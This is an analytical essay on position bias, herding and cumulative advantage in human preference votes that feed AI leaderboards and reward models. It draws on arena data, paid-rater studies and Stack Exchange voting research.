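Small effects take many votes to detect. The positions in HelpSteer2-Preference differed by 5.1 percentage points, which would be 52.55% against 47.45% if there were no ties. In n unbiased votes, the first answer's share has a standard error of 0.5/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting a lean at the usual 5% significance level, the lean must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach significance and 0.84 for the power). Therefore

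0.0255 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so n = (1.4 / 0.0255)² ≈ 3,000.

Detecting the 61% lean in the debate experiment would take only about 160 votes. Both figures assume independent votes, so a dataset in which a few people cast most of the votes would need more.

As described earlier, the count understates δ when one answer is clearly better. Showing the same pair in both orders avoids this. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic that Kirin applied to a model's scores. The score gap is the average of A's log-odds of winning in the two orders, and δ is half the difference between them.

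If answer A wins 80.7% of votes when it comes first and 63.9% when it comes second, the log-odds are 1.43 and 0.57. Their average, 1.00, is the quality gap between the two answers, and half their difference, 0.43, is the order effect δ. If both orders are used equally often, the first answer wins 58.4% of votes overall, and the log-odds of that share would give a δ of only 0.34.

Different raters should see the two orders, since a rater who sees the same pair twice may remember the first choice. The total number of votes doesn't have to rise, but each pair needs several votes. This method suits paid raters better than public arenas, where a pair of answers usually gets one vote. An arena can still compare the same two models in both orders across many prompts.

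The order effect δ can be estimated even when no pair appears in both orders. Suppose raters always see A before B, B before C and A before C, and the first answer wins with log-odds of 0.7, 0.7 and 1.2. The first two results together put A ahead of C by 1.4 − 2δ, and the direct comparison puts it ahead by 1.2 − δ. These are equal only if δ is 0.2. For answers close in quality, this design needs about nine times as many votes as random order for the same precision. It also assumes that the gap between A and C is exactly the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. If it isn't, the difference distorts the estimate of δ.

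Cai and colleagues prove that this works only if the comparisons form a suitable loop. If a developer always shows a new model before each older one and never compares the older ones with each other, the comparisons form no loop, and no amount of data can separate the new model's quality from the effect of its position.

### A position term in the regression

A regression can use all the votes at once by fitting the formula from the previous section, with a score for each model and a single δ for the whole dataset. In most statistical software, δ is the intercept. The regression allows for differences in quality, so it doesn't understate δ as the simple count does, but it assumes that order affects every voter and prompt equally.

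*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a site where people submit a dataset and a question. Two AI models each produce a full analysis, and the site shows the results in random positions with the models' names hidden. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Sun and colleagues include an intercept for position A when they estimate which features of a report, such as the number of figures, win votes. They don't report the intercept's value, and they leave it out when they calculate the leaderboard.

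Even with the value, a small order effect would be hard to confirm. By the calculation above, 2,038 votes are enough to reliably detect a first-place share of about 53% or more. The real threshold is somewhat higher because the models were often far apart in quality (the best one won 88.5% of its comparisons). The reports averaged 13 pages, so it would be useful to know whether many people skimmed the second one.

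Copilot Arena's leaderboard also has no intercept, even though Chi and colleagues logged which model's output appeared on top. Without one, its scores are closer together than they should be.

A developer can add the same term when training a pointwise reward model:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected ± δ),

with a plus sign if the chosen answer came first and a minus sign if it came second. The developer estimates δ along with the reward model and drops it when scoring new answers. If δ is 1.8 and the two scores are equal, a vote for the second answer pushes the scores apart about six times as hard as a vote for the first. That makes sense, because the voter chose the second answer despite a strong pull towards the first.

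### What it costs to ignore position

Random order gives the right ranking on average, whether or not position is recorded. But when the order effect is large, recording position lets a study reach that ranking with far fewer votes.

Suppose A is better than B by a small amount d, and the first of two equally good answers wins 86% of the time. A's chance of winning rises with d, and the slope is the rise per unit of d. The number of votes needed to detect d is proportional to the variance of a single vote divided by the square of the slope.

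Without an order effect, A's chance of winning is about ½ + 0.25d, and the variance is ½ × ½ = 0.25. With the order effect, A's chance is about 0.86 + 0.12d when it comes first and 0.14 + 0.12d when it comes second. The slope in both cases is 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.1204. If the analysis accounts for position, the variance is also 0.1204, because position predicts most votes. If it ignores position, A's chance is ½ + 0.12d and the variance is again 0.25.

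| | Slope | Variance | Variance / slope² | Votes needed, relative to no order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 86% choose the first, position in the model | 0.1204 | 0.1204 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| 86% choose the first, position ignored | 0.1204 | 0.25 | 17.2 | 4.3 |

The same figures follow from a result in Cai and colleagues' appendix that averaging votes over both orders multiplies small gaps by 4 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.48. The two multiples are 1/0.48 when the model includes position and 1/0.48² when it ignores position. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2, a site would need about 800 votes without an order effect, 1,600 with an order effect and position in the model, and 3,400 with an order effect and position ignored.

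Estimating δ adds almost nothing to these numbers, because when the order is random, an error in δ raises A's score as often as it lowers it. But the benefit depends heavily on the size of the effect. At a first-choice rate of 61%, the multiples are only 1.05 and 1.10, and at 52.55% both are within about half a percent of 1. A site that doesn't record position can't measure its own first-choice rate.

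### When the effect varies

Order may matter more for some prompts than for others. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, let the position term depend on the prompt. Their method trains a machine-learning model to predict how people would vote on each pair of AI models, in each order, for a given prompt. Averaging the predicted log-odds over the two orders cancels that prompt's position term. The method then uses the differences between predicted and real votes to correct the scores, giving more weight to pairs the site rarely shows.

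In simulations with known scores, 95% confidence intervals for Bradley–Terry scores contained the true score in 5% to 9% of runs without the correction and in 85% to 90% with it. Frauen and colleagues also applied the method to votes on 32,980 Chatbot Arena prompts, but published rankings, not estimates of the position term.

The method needs every pair of models to have some chance of appearing in each order on every kind of prompt, and its estimates become unstable when some combinations are very rare. It also can't remove an advantage that differs between answers. In the earlier example, first place added 1 to A's log-odds and 0.2 to B's, and averaging the log-odds over both orders still leaves A ahead by 0.4.

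DIAL models a separate order effect for each judge, but its judges are language models. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 of them, showing them every pair in both orders. They then kept mostly one order, swapping only 5% of pairs. A ranking that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while DIAL's ranking predicted them almost as well as before. But DIAL pools the human votes without modeling an order effect in them, so it adjusts the AI judges to match a human standard that may also have a position bias.

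Human raters rarely cast enough votes to estimate δ separately for each rater. With n votes on similar answers, the standard error of the estimate for one rater is about 2/√n, or 0.2 after 100 votes. Copilot Arena's users averaged seven votes each, and DSArena's averaged fewer than three.

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, avoid this problem by assuming that most raters have no position bias. Their model explains each vote by shared scores, the rater's own departures from those scores, the rater's bias towards one side, and noise. The fitting procedure starts with every personal term at zero and gradually allows nonzero terms, beginning with the raters whose votes give the strongest evidence for them. It stops where the model best predicts votes that weren't used to fit it.

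They tried this on three tasks, asking people which of two faces looked older, which of two images had better quality and which of two universities was more attractive. These are some of the raters that the model identified as most biased:

| Task | Left clicks | Right clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Age of faces | 191 | 9 |
| Age of faces | 90 | 270 |
| Image quality | 96 | 0 |
| Universities | 148 | 0 |
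| Universities | 253 | 324 |

The rater with 148 left clicks and none on the right is easy to spot without a statistical model. The model is more useful for detecting raters who only sometimes click without looking, such as the one with 90 left clicks and 270 right clicks. The last row is less convincing evidence of bias, because roughly one unbiased rater in 300 would show an imbalance that large by chance, and the study had 340 raters.

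In the image task, seven of the ten raters with the strongest position bias never chose the right-hand image. Xu and colleagues checked the website and found that it preselected the left button, so a lazy rater could submit the default. Removing the default would have been easier than modelling its effect. Raters like these can also distort estimates of taste. Nine of the ten raters in that task whose preferences, as estimated by the model, differed most from everyone else's had clicked the same side every time.

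The order effects of the two face-age raters in the table would partly cancel in an overall total, so each rater's counts are worth checking separately when there are enough votes.

### Keeping only votes for the second answer

Another approach is to discard the votes most likely to come from people who didn't compare the two options. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 automated judges predict programmers' choices. For code completion, they used votes from Copilot Arena but kept only those for the second completion, because people may accept the first without really looking at the second.

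The filter works surprisingly well. Suppose one completion is better by 1, is equally likely to be shown first or second, and δ is 1.8. The better completion gets about 84% of the votes cast for whichever completion is shown second, but only 58% of the votes cast for whichever is shown first. When two completions are nearly equal, votes for the second are only 14% of the total but contain 86% of the information that a model with a position term could extract from all the votes. A site using the filter would need about 2.4 times as many votes as it would without an order effect, compared with 4.3 times if it ignored position and 2.1 times if it modelled position.

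This calculation assumes that all voters are alike. Suppose instead that 72% of votes come from users who always take the first completion and 28% from users who compare carefully. On equal pairs, the first completion still wins 86% of the time, but every vote the filter keeps comes from the careful users. Their votes are more informative, but these users may be more experienced than others or working on code where mistakes have serious consequences, and their tastes may differ too. The filter also discards half of their votes on equal pairs.

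It also selects unusual pairs. With a δ of 1.8, a pair is over five times as likely to survive if the second completion is better by 1 than if it is worse by 1. Without an order effect, the ratio would be 2.7. In many of the surviving pairs, the first completion probably has an obvious flaw. Mittal and colleagues then estimate how much programmers value qualities such as clarity and correct logic, and a sample like this could exaggerate the importance of the flaws that are easiest to notice.

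After filtering, the correct answer is always the second completion, so a judge that always chose it would score 100% in the original order. Mittal and colleagues guard against this by also running every pair with the completions swapped. But nobody can estimate δ from the filtered votes, because none went to the first completion. It would be safer to keep all the votes, add a position term, and then check whether the results hold when using only the votes for the second completion.

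### Which datasets keep the display order

All of these methods need to know what each voter saw first, and public datasets differ in whether they include it.

| Dataset | Is the display order in the data? |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference, HelpSteer3-Preference | Yes. The sign of the grade shows whether the first or second response won |
| Chatbot Arena | Apparently. Votes name the first or second model as the winner |
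| EDIT-Bench (votes on AI edits to code) | Apparently. The label gives the first or second edit as the winner |
| Copilot Arena | In the site's logs, but the initial public release was a small hand-picked sample |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (2022) | No. Each record has only a "chosen" and a "rejected" text |
| Pairs built from Reddit or Stack Exchange | No. Researchers made the pairs after the voting, and the order of the page at each vote is missing |

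Chatbot Arena and EDIT-Bench appear to record the order of the responses, but a label such as "first" is useful only if it matches the position on the voter's screen. Even when the original data has the order, later processing can remove it. Converting HelpSteer's grades to "chosen" and "rejected" does so unless the developer adds a field for position. Wedgwood and colleagues shuffled three datasets after the votes were in, which removed the order from their combined version.

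## Can votes from paid raters on controlled pairs show cumulative advantage?

Votes from paid raters usually can't show cumulative advantage, because raters judge the pairs they are assigned and never see anyone else's vote. An early lead therefore can't attract more votes, however strongly order sways each rater. Paid people do follow a crowd when they can see one, so it is the hidden votes that prevent the effect, not the payment. Votes can still influence later data, for example by affecting which models an arena shows most or which answers a chatbot writes next. These influences mostly change how often people see an answer, and only occasionally its chance of winning once they do.

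### Why a lead doesn't grow

*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) describes an ordinary study in which 100 university students, paid by the hour, saw two answers to each question side by side. An AI had written one answer and a real user of a discussion site the other. The order was random for each item, and nobody told the students which answer came from the AI. One of their tasks was to pick the answer they would rather like or endorse.

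An early lead grows only if votes change what later people see, the same item keeps getting votes, and people respond to the change. The sorted version of the Music Lab experiment met all three conditions, but collecting votes from paid raters normally doesn't meet the first two.

| | Sorted Music Lab | Paid raters on assigned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Does a vote change what the next person sees? | Yes, it raises the song's count and can move it up the page | No, votes stay hidden and have no effect on the order |
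| Can a leading item collect more votes than planned? | Yes, for as long as visitors keep choosing it | No, the project sets the number of votes per pair |
| Can people ignore the trailing item? | Yes, the median visitor played one song out of 48 | Only by skimming, or not at all if they have to open both answers |

Even a strong position bias doesn't make one rater's vote depend on another's. Suppose three paid raters were as biased as Copilot Arena's users, and all saw the same two equally good answers in the same order. Each would have an 86% chance of choosing the first answer, whatever the others had chosen, so all three would choose it 64% of the time.

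Some projects might request extra votes when the first raters disagree. The number of votes on a pair would then depend on earlier votes, but this wouldn't favor either answer, because the extra raters would be just as free to choose the one with fewer votes.

### Paid people also follow a crowd

Experiments on ranked lists suggest that payment does not provide this protection, even though the clearest cases of herding come from unpaid visitors to websites. Hogg and Lerman's workers and van de Rijt's participants were all paid on Mechanical Turk, and both groups responded to vote counts.

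| | Earlier votes hidden | Earlier votes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | HelpSteer raters: no way to herd | Mechanical Turk workers: herding in both experiments |
| Unpaid | Arena visitors judging their own prompts: no way to herd on a pair | Music Lab visitors and news-site readers: herding |

In this table, people herd wherever they can see votes, whether or not they are paid, so payment clearly doesn't prevent herding. Paid raters might still herd somewhat more or less than volunteers, because none of these experiments varied the pay while keeping everything else the same.

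Arena also hides model names while users vote, so voters can't respond to a model's place on the leaderboard, which is a kind of social signal. According to Arena, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the rankings. In a separate mode, users choose two named models to compare. Those votes don't count either, but the company still collects them for research, and reputation probably influenced some of the choices that a reward model trained on them would learn from.

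### An invented majority

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) mainly tested AI judges but also gave some of the tests to people. The human tests are closer to preference voting than the experiments with songs or news stories, because paid workers compared two AI answers to the same question.

Each test used 75 Mechanical Turk workers in 25 groups of three. Each group judged 15 pairs of answers to one question, seeing every pair twice with one thing changed. That made 750 comparisons and 2,250 individual judgments per test. The workers had approval rates above 97% on more than 10,000 earlier tasks and had to pass a short qualification round.

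In the order test, workers saw each pair twice, with the answers reversed the second time. They had to click to open System A's answer and then System B's, so they couldn't overlook one. Koo and colleagues counted a pair as biased if a worker chose the same position both times. Workers chose the more popular position both times in 20% of pairs, while coin flips would give about 25%.

A figure below 25% doesn't mean that order had no effect. People with real preferences usually stick with the same answer when it moves, so they pick the same position twice less often than a coin would. The formula for order effects gives a better test:

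(share choosing first both times) / (share choosing second both times) = e^(2δ).

The quality gap between the answers cancels out of this ratio. If both shares were 20%, δ would be 0, but if one were 20% and the other 10%, δ would be about 0.35 in magnitude. Koo and colleagues published only the larger share for human raters, so the order effect could be anywhere from zero to substantial.

The majority test added a false note under the answers, such as "85% of people believe that System A is better". When the pair appeared a second time, the note named the other system. Workers followed the note both times in 47% of pairs, nearly twice the 25% expected from random choices. If the answers were equally good and all workers responded alike, each would follow the note about 69% of the time (the square root of 0.47), a shift of 0.78 in log-odds. The shift would have to be larger if the answers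 differed in quality.

Perhaps half of the majority note's pull came from naming one of the systems, not from the majority. In another test, workers read an irrelevant note about one system, for example that System B likes to eat apples and oranges. They chose the named system both times in 35% of pairs, which is a pull of 0.37 by the same calculation.

The study is small, with 25 questions per test. Workers also saw the same pair with opposite majorities, and those who noticed would have had good reason to ignore the notes. But an 85% majority is much more lopsided than a lead of one or two votes. The experiment shows that a social signal can sway paid raters even when both answers are on the screen, whether by changing their opinion or by giving them an excuse not to read carefully. It doesn't show cumulative advantage, because the false majority stayed at 85% however people voted.

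### What payment may change instead

Payment can affect how carefully people work. Koo and colleagues paid $2.50 for 30 comparisons, so a worker who spent a minute on each earned $5 an hour, and one who spent 20 seconds earned $15. Hourly pay, as in *Too Good to Be Real?*, removes this reason to hurry. A hurried rater may read only the first answer, so the way a project pays could change its order effect δ. This is a reasonable guess, but testing it would take an experiment with different pay schemes.

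Paid raters may also try to give the answer that the client expects. In a separate task, Koo and colleagues asked six workers to rank 13 answers to each question. They told the workers that their work would be "checked later for the approval" and for access to the next task, and offered bonuses for good work. Such checks catch careless raters, but they also give raters who expect to be compared with other people a reason to pick the answer most people would probably pick, even without seeing any votes.

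This could become a feedback loop if a project kept only the raters who agreed with its existing labels. The first raters' tastes would then affect who votes later. No individual pair would gain votes, but later labels would resemble the early ones more than labels from a fresh group of raters would.

### Where earlier votes still matter

Several other arrangements let earlier votes affect later data. They differ in whether those votes increase how often people see an item, how many votes it collects, or its chance of winning when people see it.

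| Arrangement | Exposure | Vote total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second rater sees the first label | Unchanged | Fixed in advance | Shifts once, towards the first label |
| An arena compares uncertain pairs of models more often | Falls as a pair collects votes | Evens out | Unchanged |
| An arena shows leading models more often | Rises for leaders | Rises for leaders | Unchanged |
| The winning answer becomes part of the next conversation | Unchanged | Unchanged | May rise for the same developer's models |
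| A developer trains on arena data | Rises if the new model leads | Rises if the new model leads | May rise, because voters like the answers more |
| A reward model shapes the next answers | Rises for the style it favors | Rises with exposure | Unchanged if raters judge independently |

#### A second rater who sees the first label

Some projects have a reviewer check each label instead of collecting a second one independently. Experiments with AI suggestions suggest how seeing the first label might affect the reviewer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 people to tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked alone, while others saw tags suggested by a language model. In one version, the screen listed "Suggested tags" without mentioning AI, so as far as participants could tell, the tags could have come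 from anyone.

Reviewers accepted many of the suggestions, and the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. They felt more confident but didn't work faster. On the main dataset, they averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, though part of the extra time went on a question about the suggestions. They also didn't fail more of the basic comprehension checks. A suggested label can therefore influence reviewers even when they aren't being lazy.

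All five people who tagged a quote in one version of the task saw the same suggestions, so the suggestions were a constant bias. A majority vote can enlarge such a bias even though the first person's choice has no effect on the fifth person's. If a suggestion raises each person's chance of choosing a tag from 50% to 60%, the chance that at least three out of five choose it rises from 50% to 68%.

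*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found similar effects in a more objective task, correcting AI-generated labels on emissions tables. People with a more favorable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. The accuracy of the AI's labels on the first three screens didn't affect how people handled the next seven, so at least in this task, early impressions didn't carry over.

A human reviewer who sees another person's label could create a short feedback loop. Suppose the first label influences the reviewer as much as the 85% note influenced Koo and colleagues' workers, though one person's opinion would probably have less influence.

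| | Reviewer can't see the first label | Reviewer sees the first label |
|---|---|---|
| Equal answers: the two raters agree | 50% | 69% |
| A better by 1: the two raters agree | 61% | 75% |
| A better by 1: the reviewer picks A | 73% | 77% |

Agreement rises much more than accuracy, so a project that measured the quality of its data by agreement would overestimate it. A reward model trained on the reviewers' labels would also learn a score gap of about 1.24 instead of 1. If the project drops pairs on which raters disagree, it will keep many that independent raters would have disagreed on.

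With one reviewer, the first rater's luck can affect only one more label. A long chain of reviewers who each saw all the earlier labels would meet every condition for cumulative advantage, even if all were paid.

#### Which models an arena compares

An arena has to choose two models for every vote, and it can use earlier votes to do so. Chiang and colleagues proposed a rule that makes the chance of showing pair a proportional to

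√(Σ/n) − √(Σ/(n + 1)),

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and Σ is the estimated variance of its result. The difference is how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty. If the variances are equal, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as a pair with 400. Votes already received therefore make further votes less likely, the opposite of cumulative advantage. In a simulation, random choice needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates as precisely as this rule did with 4,400.

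Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the arena worked quite differently in practice. From January to March 2025, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the arena. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience.

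The two sides disagree about fairness, but both accept that leading models get more battles. Extra battles add to a model's vote count but don't raise its win rate, and Bradley–Terry scores depend on the win rate.

Showing a model more often can even undo early luck. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that the votes on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29 for the top model. With that much uncertainty, a model could be leading partly by chance. Showing it more often brings in new votes from people who don't know it is leading, which move its score towards its true level. In a sorted list of songs, the extra attention would instead have helped to keep a lucky song on top.

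Unequal sampling can still change a ranking if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit. Suppose people prefer model X to Y 55% of the time, X to Z 60% of the time, and Y to Z 80% of the time. No set of scores reproduces all three results. If the three pairs come up equally often, the best-fitting scores put Y ahead of X by 0.14. With the same preferences, if X meets Y ten times as often as either meets Z, X is ahead by 0.15. Sargent and colleagues point out that different sampling policies can give different rankings even with an unlimited number of votes.

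The standard remedy is to divide each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair, which Arena's reweighting is meant to do. A reward model trained on the raw votes would need a similar correction. But reweighting can't replace comparisons that no longer happen. Singh and colleagues found that the arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models without announcing it. In their simulation of four models with a changing mix of prompts, removing one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four.

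#### Testing many versions in private

The other main dispute is about selecting which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 versions of its models anonymously before releasing Llama 4, and Singh and colleagues argue that publishing only the best of many scores rewards luck. In their simulation, the best of ten versions scored about 100 points higher than a single one. LMArena objects that this figure depends on how much variation the researchers assumed, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of battles against an otherwise equal model.

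A lucky lead of any size should fade as new people vote, since they can't see it. Another 3,000 votes would cut an 11-point error roughly in half. This selection bias isn't cumulative advantage, though it is a good reason to distrust a newly published score.

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names, which amounts to a tiny parallel-worlds experiment. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them, which Singh and colleagues present as an unfair benefit of submitting twice. But each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If early votes had strongly attracted later ones, the copies could have ended up much further apart. Two copies are too few to rule out a weak effect.

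#### A win that carries into the next question

In the arena, a vote can affect the odds of the next one when the user asks a follow-up question after voting. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that the site then draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as part of the conversation. Google's Gemini models did better in these later rounds when the previous winner was also a Gemini model.

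Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports a related effect in the site's ordinary one-model chats. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Models from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier turns had an advantage in these battles, and voters also favored the answer on the left. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry fit in May, but didn't report how large either bias was.

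The advantage from writing a winning answer probably fades quickly. Suppose two equally good developers met in every round, and having written the last winning answer added 0.2 to a developer's log-odds. The winner of the first round would win the second 55% of the time and the third only 50.5%. The real effect might last longer because older answers stay in the conversation, but about 70% of votes in LMArena's data were the first in their session, with no earlier win to carry over.

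Ordinary chats are different because users choose the model themselves. If people choose a developer's models because they rank highly, those models will have written more of the earlier turns, and the developer's models will enter more battles with an advantage. Popularity could then raise win rates, which is much closer to cumulative advantage. The new term should remove most of this effect from the leaderboard, but it doesn't alter the raw votes, so a reward model trained on them could still learn to favor the popular developer's style.

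#### From one training round to the next

Developers can also turn exposure into better results by training on the data they collect. Arena gives companies conversation data from tests of their unreleased models. Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the examples coming from the arena. Its win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On a general knowledge test, it did slightly worse with arena data than without.

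LMArena points out that an AI judge decided these wins, so they don't prove that human voters would respond the same way. If human voters did, a leading company would get more battles and therefore more data, which would make its next model stronger and bring it still more battles. That loop could widen the gap between companies. But the stronger models would give answers that voters like more, so the loop wouldn't make votes a less accurate record of what voters prefer.

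A similar loop can occur with paid raters when a developer alternates between collecting votes and training a chatbot. In the earlier example with an optimization strength of 10, a reward model that overvalued lists by 0.1 raised the share of answers with lists from 50% to 73%. Suppose raters who don't care about lists now compare pairs of answers from the new chatbot. In 39% of pairs, only one answer has a list, and it wins half the time. Lists therefore appear in 73% of both the chosen and the rejected answers.

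What happens next depends on which votes the developer uses and where training starts. The table assumes equal numbers of pairs in both rounds.

| Votes used for the second reward model | Lists after training again from the original chatbot | Lists after training further from the new chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New votes only | 50% | 73% |
| Old and new votes together | 64% | 83% |
| New votes only, with the same tilt as before | 73% | 88% |

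The rise from 73% to 83% happens because the old votes count twice, once through the chatbot they helped to train and again through the new reward model. It resembles cumulative advantage, but nobody in the second round favored lists. In the last row, the votes' bias toward lists stays the same, and lists become more common because training applies that bias repeatedly.

New votes can correct a mistake only if raters still see both kinds of answer. Once 99% of answers contain lists, just 2% of pairs have a list in only one answer, so even a strong preference against lists would barely affect the votes. In van de Rijt's experiment, the better option similarly disappeared from view gradually when people saw only what earlier participants had chosen. A developer can avoid this by having several models write the answers, as HelpSteer3-Preference did with 17 models.

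## Do reward models trained on forum votes inherit cumulative advantage?

Reward models trained on forum votes probably inherit some cumulative advantage, though more as noise than as a consistent bias. Forum voters see ranked replies with running scores, and there is good evidence that early votes and high positions bring in more votes. But a reward model's only input is the text. If a reply got ahead by pure luck, nothing in its text explains the lead, so luck mostly weakens what the model learns. But if a recognizable kind of reply, such as a quick one, tends to get the advantage, the model could learn a lasting preference for it. Researchers have measured how early votes affect later votes much better than how votes affect rewards.

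### From a page of replies to training pairs

Askell and colleagues (2021) were among the first to train a reward model on forum votes, including votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit, before training it on ordinary preference data. According to Wang and colleagues in *WorldPM*, training on forum votes first reduced the number of ordinary preference votes the model needed.

WorldPM repeats this on a much larger scale. Wang and colleagues took 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on Stack Exchange did best on other kinds of preference data, so the researchers drew the full set of 15 million pairs from that forum and trained models of up to 72 billion parameters. They picked the two replies in each pair at random from the same post and treated a lead of one net vote the same as a lead of a thousand.

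Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, made the size of the lead count. They used 905,000 Stack Exchange posts and a different loss:

loss = max(0, λ − (r_chosen − r_rejected)), where λ = log₁₀(votes for chosen / votes for rejected).

The model stops changing a pair's scores once the gap between them reaches λ. If one answer has four votes and the other has two, λ is 0.30. At 40 votes to 10, λ is 0.60.

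In the earlier two-answer example, the weaker answer won 40 to 10 when it was on top, so this loss would train the model to score it well above the better one. Under WorldPM's rule, the size of a lead makes no difference, but a lead that keeps the better reply from overtaking still produces a wrong label.

The Stanford dataset of Reddit comments uses the timestamp rule described earlier, which aims to keep a pair only if the later comment scored higher. WorldPM's rule, by contrast, does not account for when a reply was posted or where it appeared on the page. Wang and colleagues discuss noise in the votes at some length, but not exposure.

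### How much early votes matter on Stack Exchange

Separating luck from quality is hard on a live forum. A good answer gets more votes both early and late, so early and late votes are correlated even if nobody looks at the score. Stack Exchange also sorts answers by votes, so a higher score usually comes with a higher position. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, addressed both problems with instrumental variables, a method economists often use when they can't run an experiment.

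We can estimate how early votes affect later ones by finding something that changes an answer's early votes but can't affect its later votes in any other way. Suppose answers posted first get two extra early votes because of their timing, and later get one more vote than other answers. If timing acts only through the early votes, each early vote must have led to half a later vote on average.

Dev and colleagues needed two such variables to separate the effect of score from that of position. They used the time between the question and the answer, and the order in which the answers were posted. Their data covered about 1.9 million answers from three Stack Exchange sites, up to September 2017. For each question, they counted the first 5% of all votes on its answers as early and the rest as late, and repeated the analysis with cut-offs up to 30%. They predicted each answer's early score and position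 from these two variables, then estimated how its later votes depended on those predictions. They also adjusted for the answerer's reputation from previous answers, as a rough stand-in for skill.

| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instrumental variables | Early position, ordinary regression | Early position, instrumental variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
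| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User (computing) | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

These figures use the 5% cut-off. The ordinary regression, which mixes influence with quality, gives estimates for early votes that are about twice as large. So roughly half of the apparent link between early and late votes comes from something other than influence, presumably mostly quality. The rest is evidence that early votes on a real forum lead to later ones.

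Dev and colleagues describe a logarithmic scale for a related analysis. If they used it here too, doubling an answer's early score (plus one) would raise its later score (plus one) by about 28% on the mathematics site, 36% on English and 74% on Super User, all less than proportional increases. In the earlier models, a false lead shrinks when people respond this weakly to the count, unless the lead also moves the answer to a better position, as it does on Stack Exchange.

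The position estimates are harder to interpret. Dev and colleagues number the top place 1, so a positive effect would mean that answers further down the page gained more votes. They treat it as an advantage for higher places, so they presumably reversed the scale somewhere, but they don't explain the coding. Separating position from score also depends on small differences between two closely related measures of timing. I put much more weight on the finding that position and score together matter than on the estimates of how much each contributes.

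The method also assumes that timing affects later votes only through early votes and position, which the data can't confirm. This may not hold, because people who answer late can read the earlier answers and improve on them, or may write only when those answers are poor. Any answers posted after the cut-off would also have less time to collect later votes. Dev and colleagues simplify further by assuming that every later voter sees the same early scores in the same order, uses the default sorting, and isn't swayed by links from elsewhere.

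They also found that the effect of early votes fell as they moved the cut-off later, from 0.44 at 5% to 0.29 at 30% on the English site, and concluded that the first few votes matter most. That may be true, but a later cut-off also leaves fewer votes to explain, so part of the fall may be an arithmetic effect.

The estimates agree in direction with the news-site experiment described earlier, which is reassuring because that experiment randomized the first vote and didn't need these assumptions.

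### Does popularity still track quality?

Early votes can attract later ones without putting many bad items ahead of good ones. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) is the more optimistic study on this question. Stoddard recorded votes on links every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014, on five sections of Reddit and on Hacker News, a similar site about technology.

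Stoddard first found a clear case where luck affected an article's score on Hacker News. Articles enter the site's main ranking once their score passes a threshold, and the ranking shows 30 articles per page. He compared articles that entered within half an hour of submission with exactly three upvotes. Whether they started on the first page or a later one depended on what else was in the ranking at the time. Those that started on the first page had a median final score of 35, compared with five for the second page and four for the third.

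To estimate quality, he modelled the expected number of votes in each ten-minute interval as

exp(p + q + a × age + b × log(score)),

where p depends on the article's position and q on its quality. The other two terms allow for fading interest and for the pull of the displayed score. This is visibility times appeal again, since exp(p + q) is exp(p) times exp(q). Seeing the same article in several positions makes it possible to tell the two apart. As a check, Stoddard fitted a similar model to the Music Lab worlds with visible counts, and it predicted the relative success of songs in the independent group well.

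The correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 on the Reddit sections. Few mediocre articles became big hits, but how often the more popular of two items is also the better one matters more for a reward model. If quality and score both follow bell curves after rescaling, a correlation of 0.54 puts about 69% of random pairs in the right order, and 0.80 puts about 80%. The same method gave a correlation of 0.57 for the Music Lab, an experiment famous for its unpredictable results, so score tracked quality about as weakly in some parts of Reddit.

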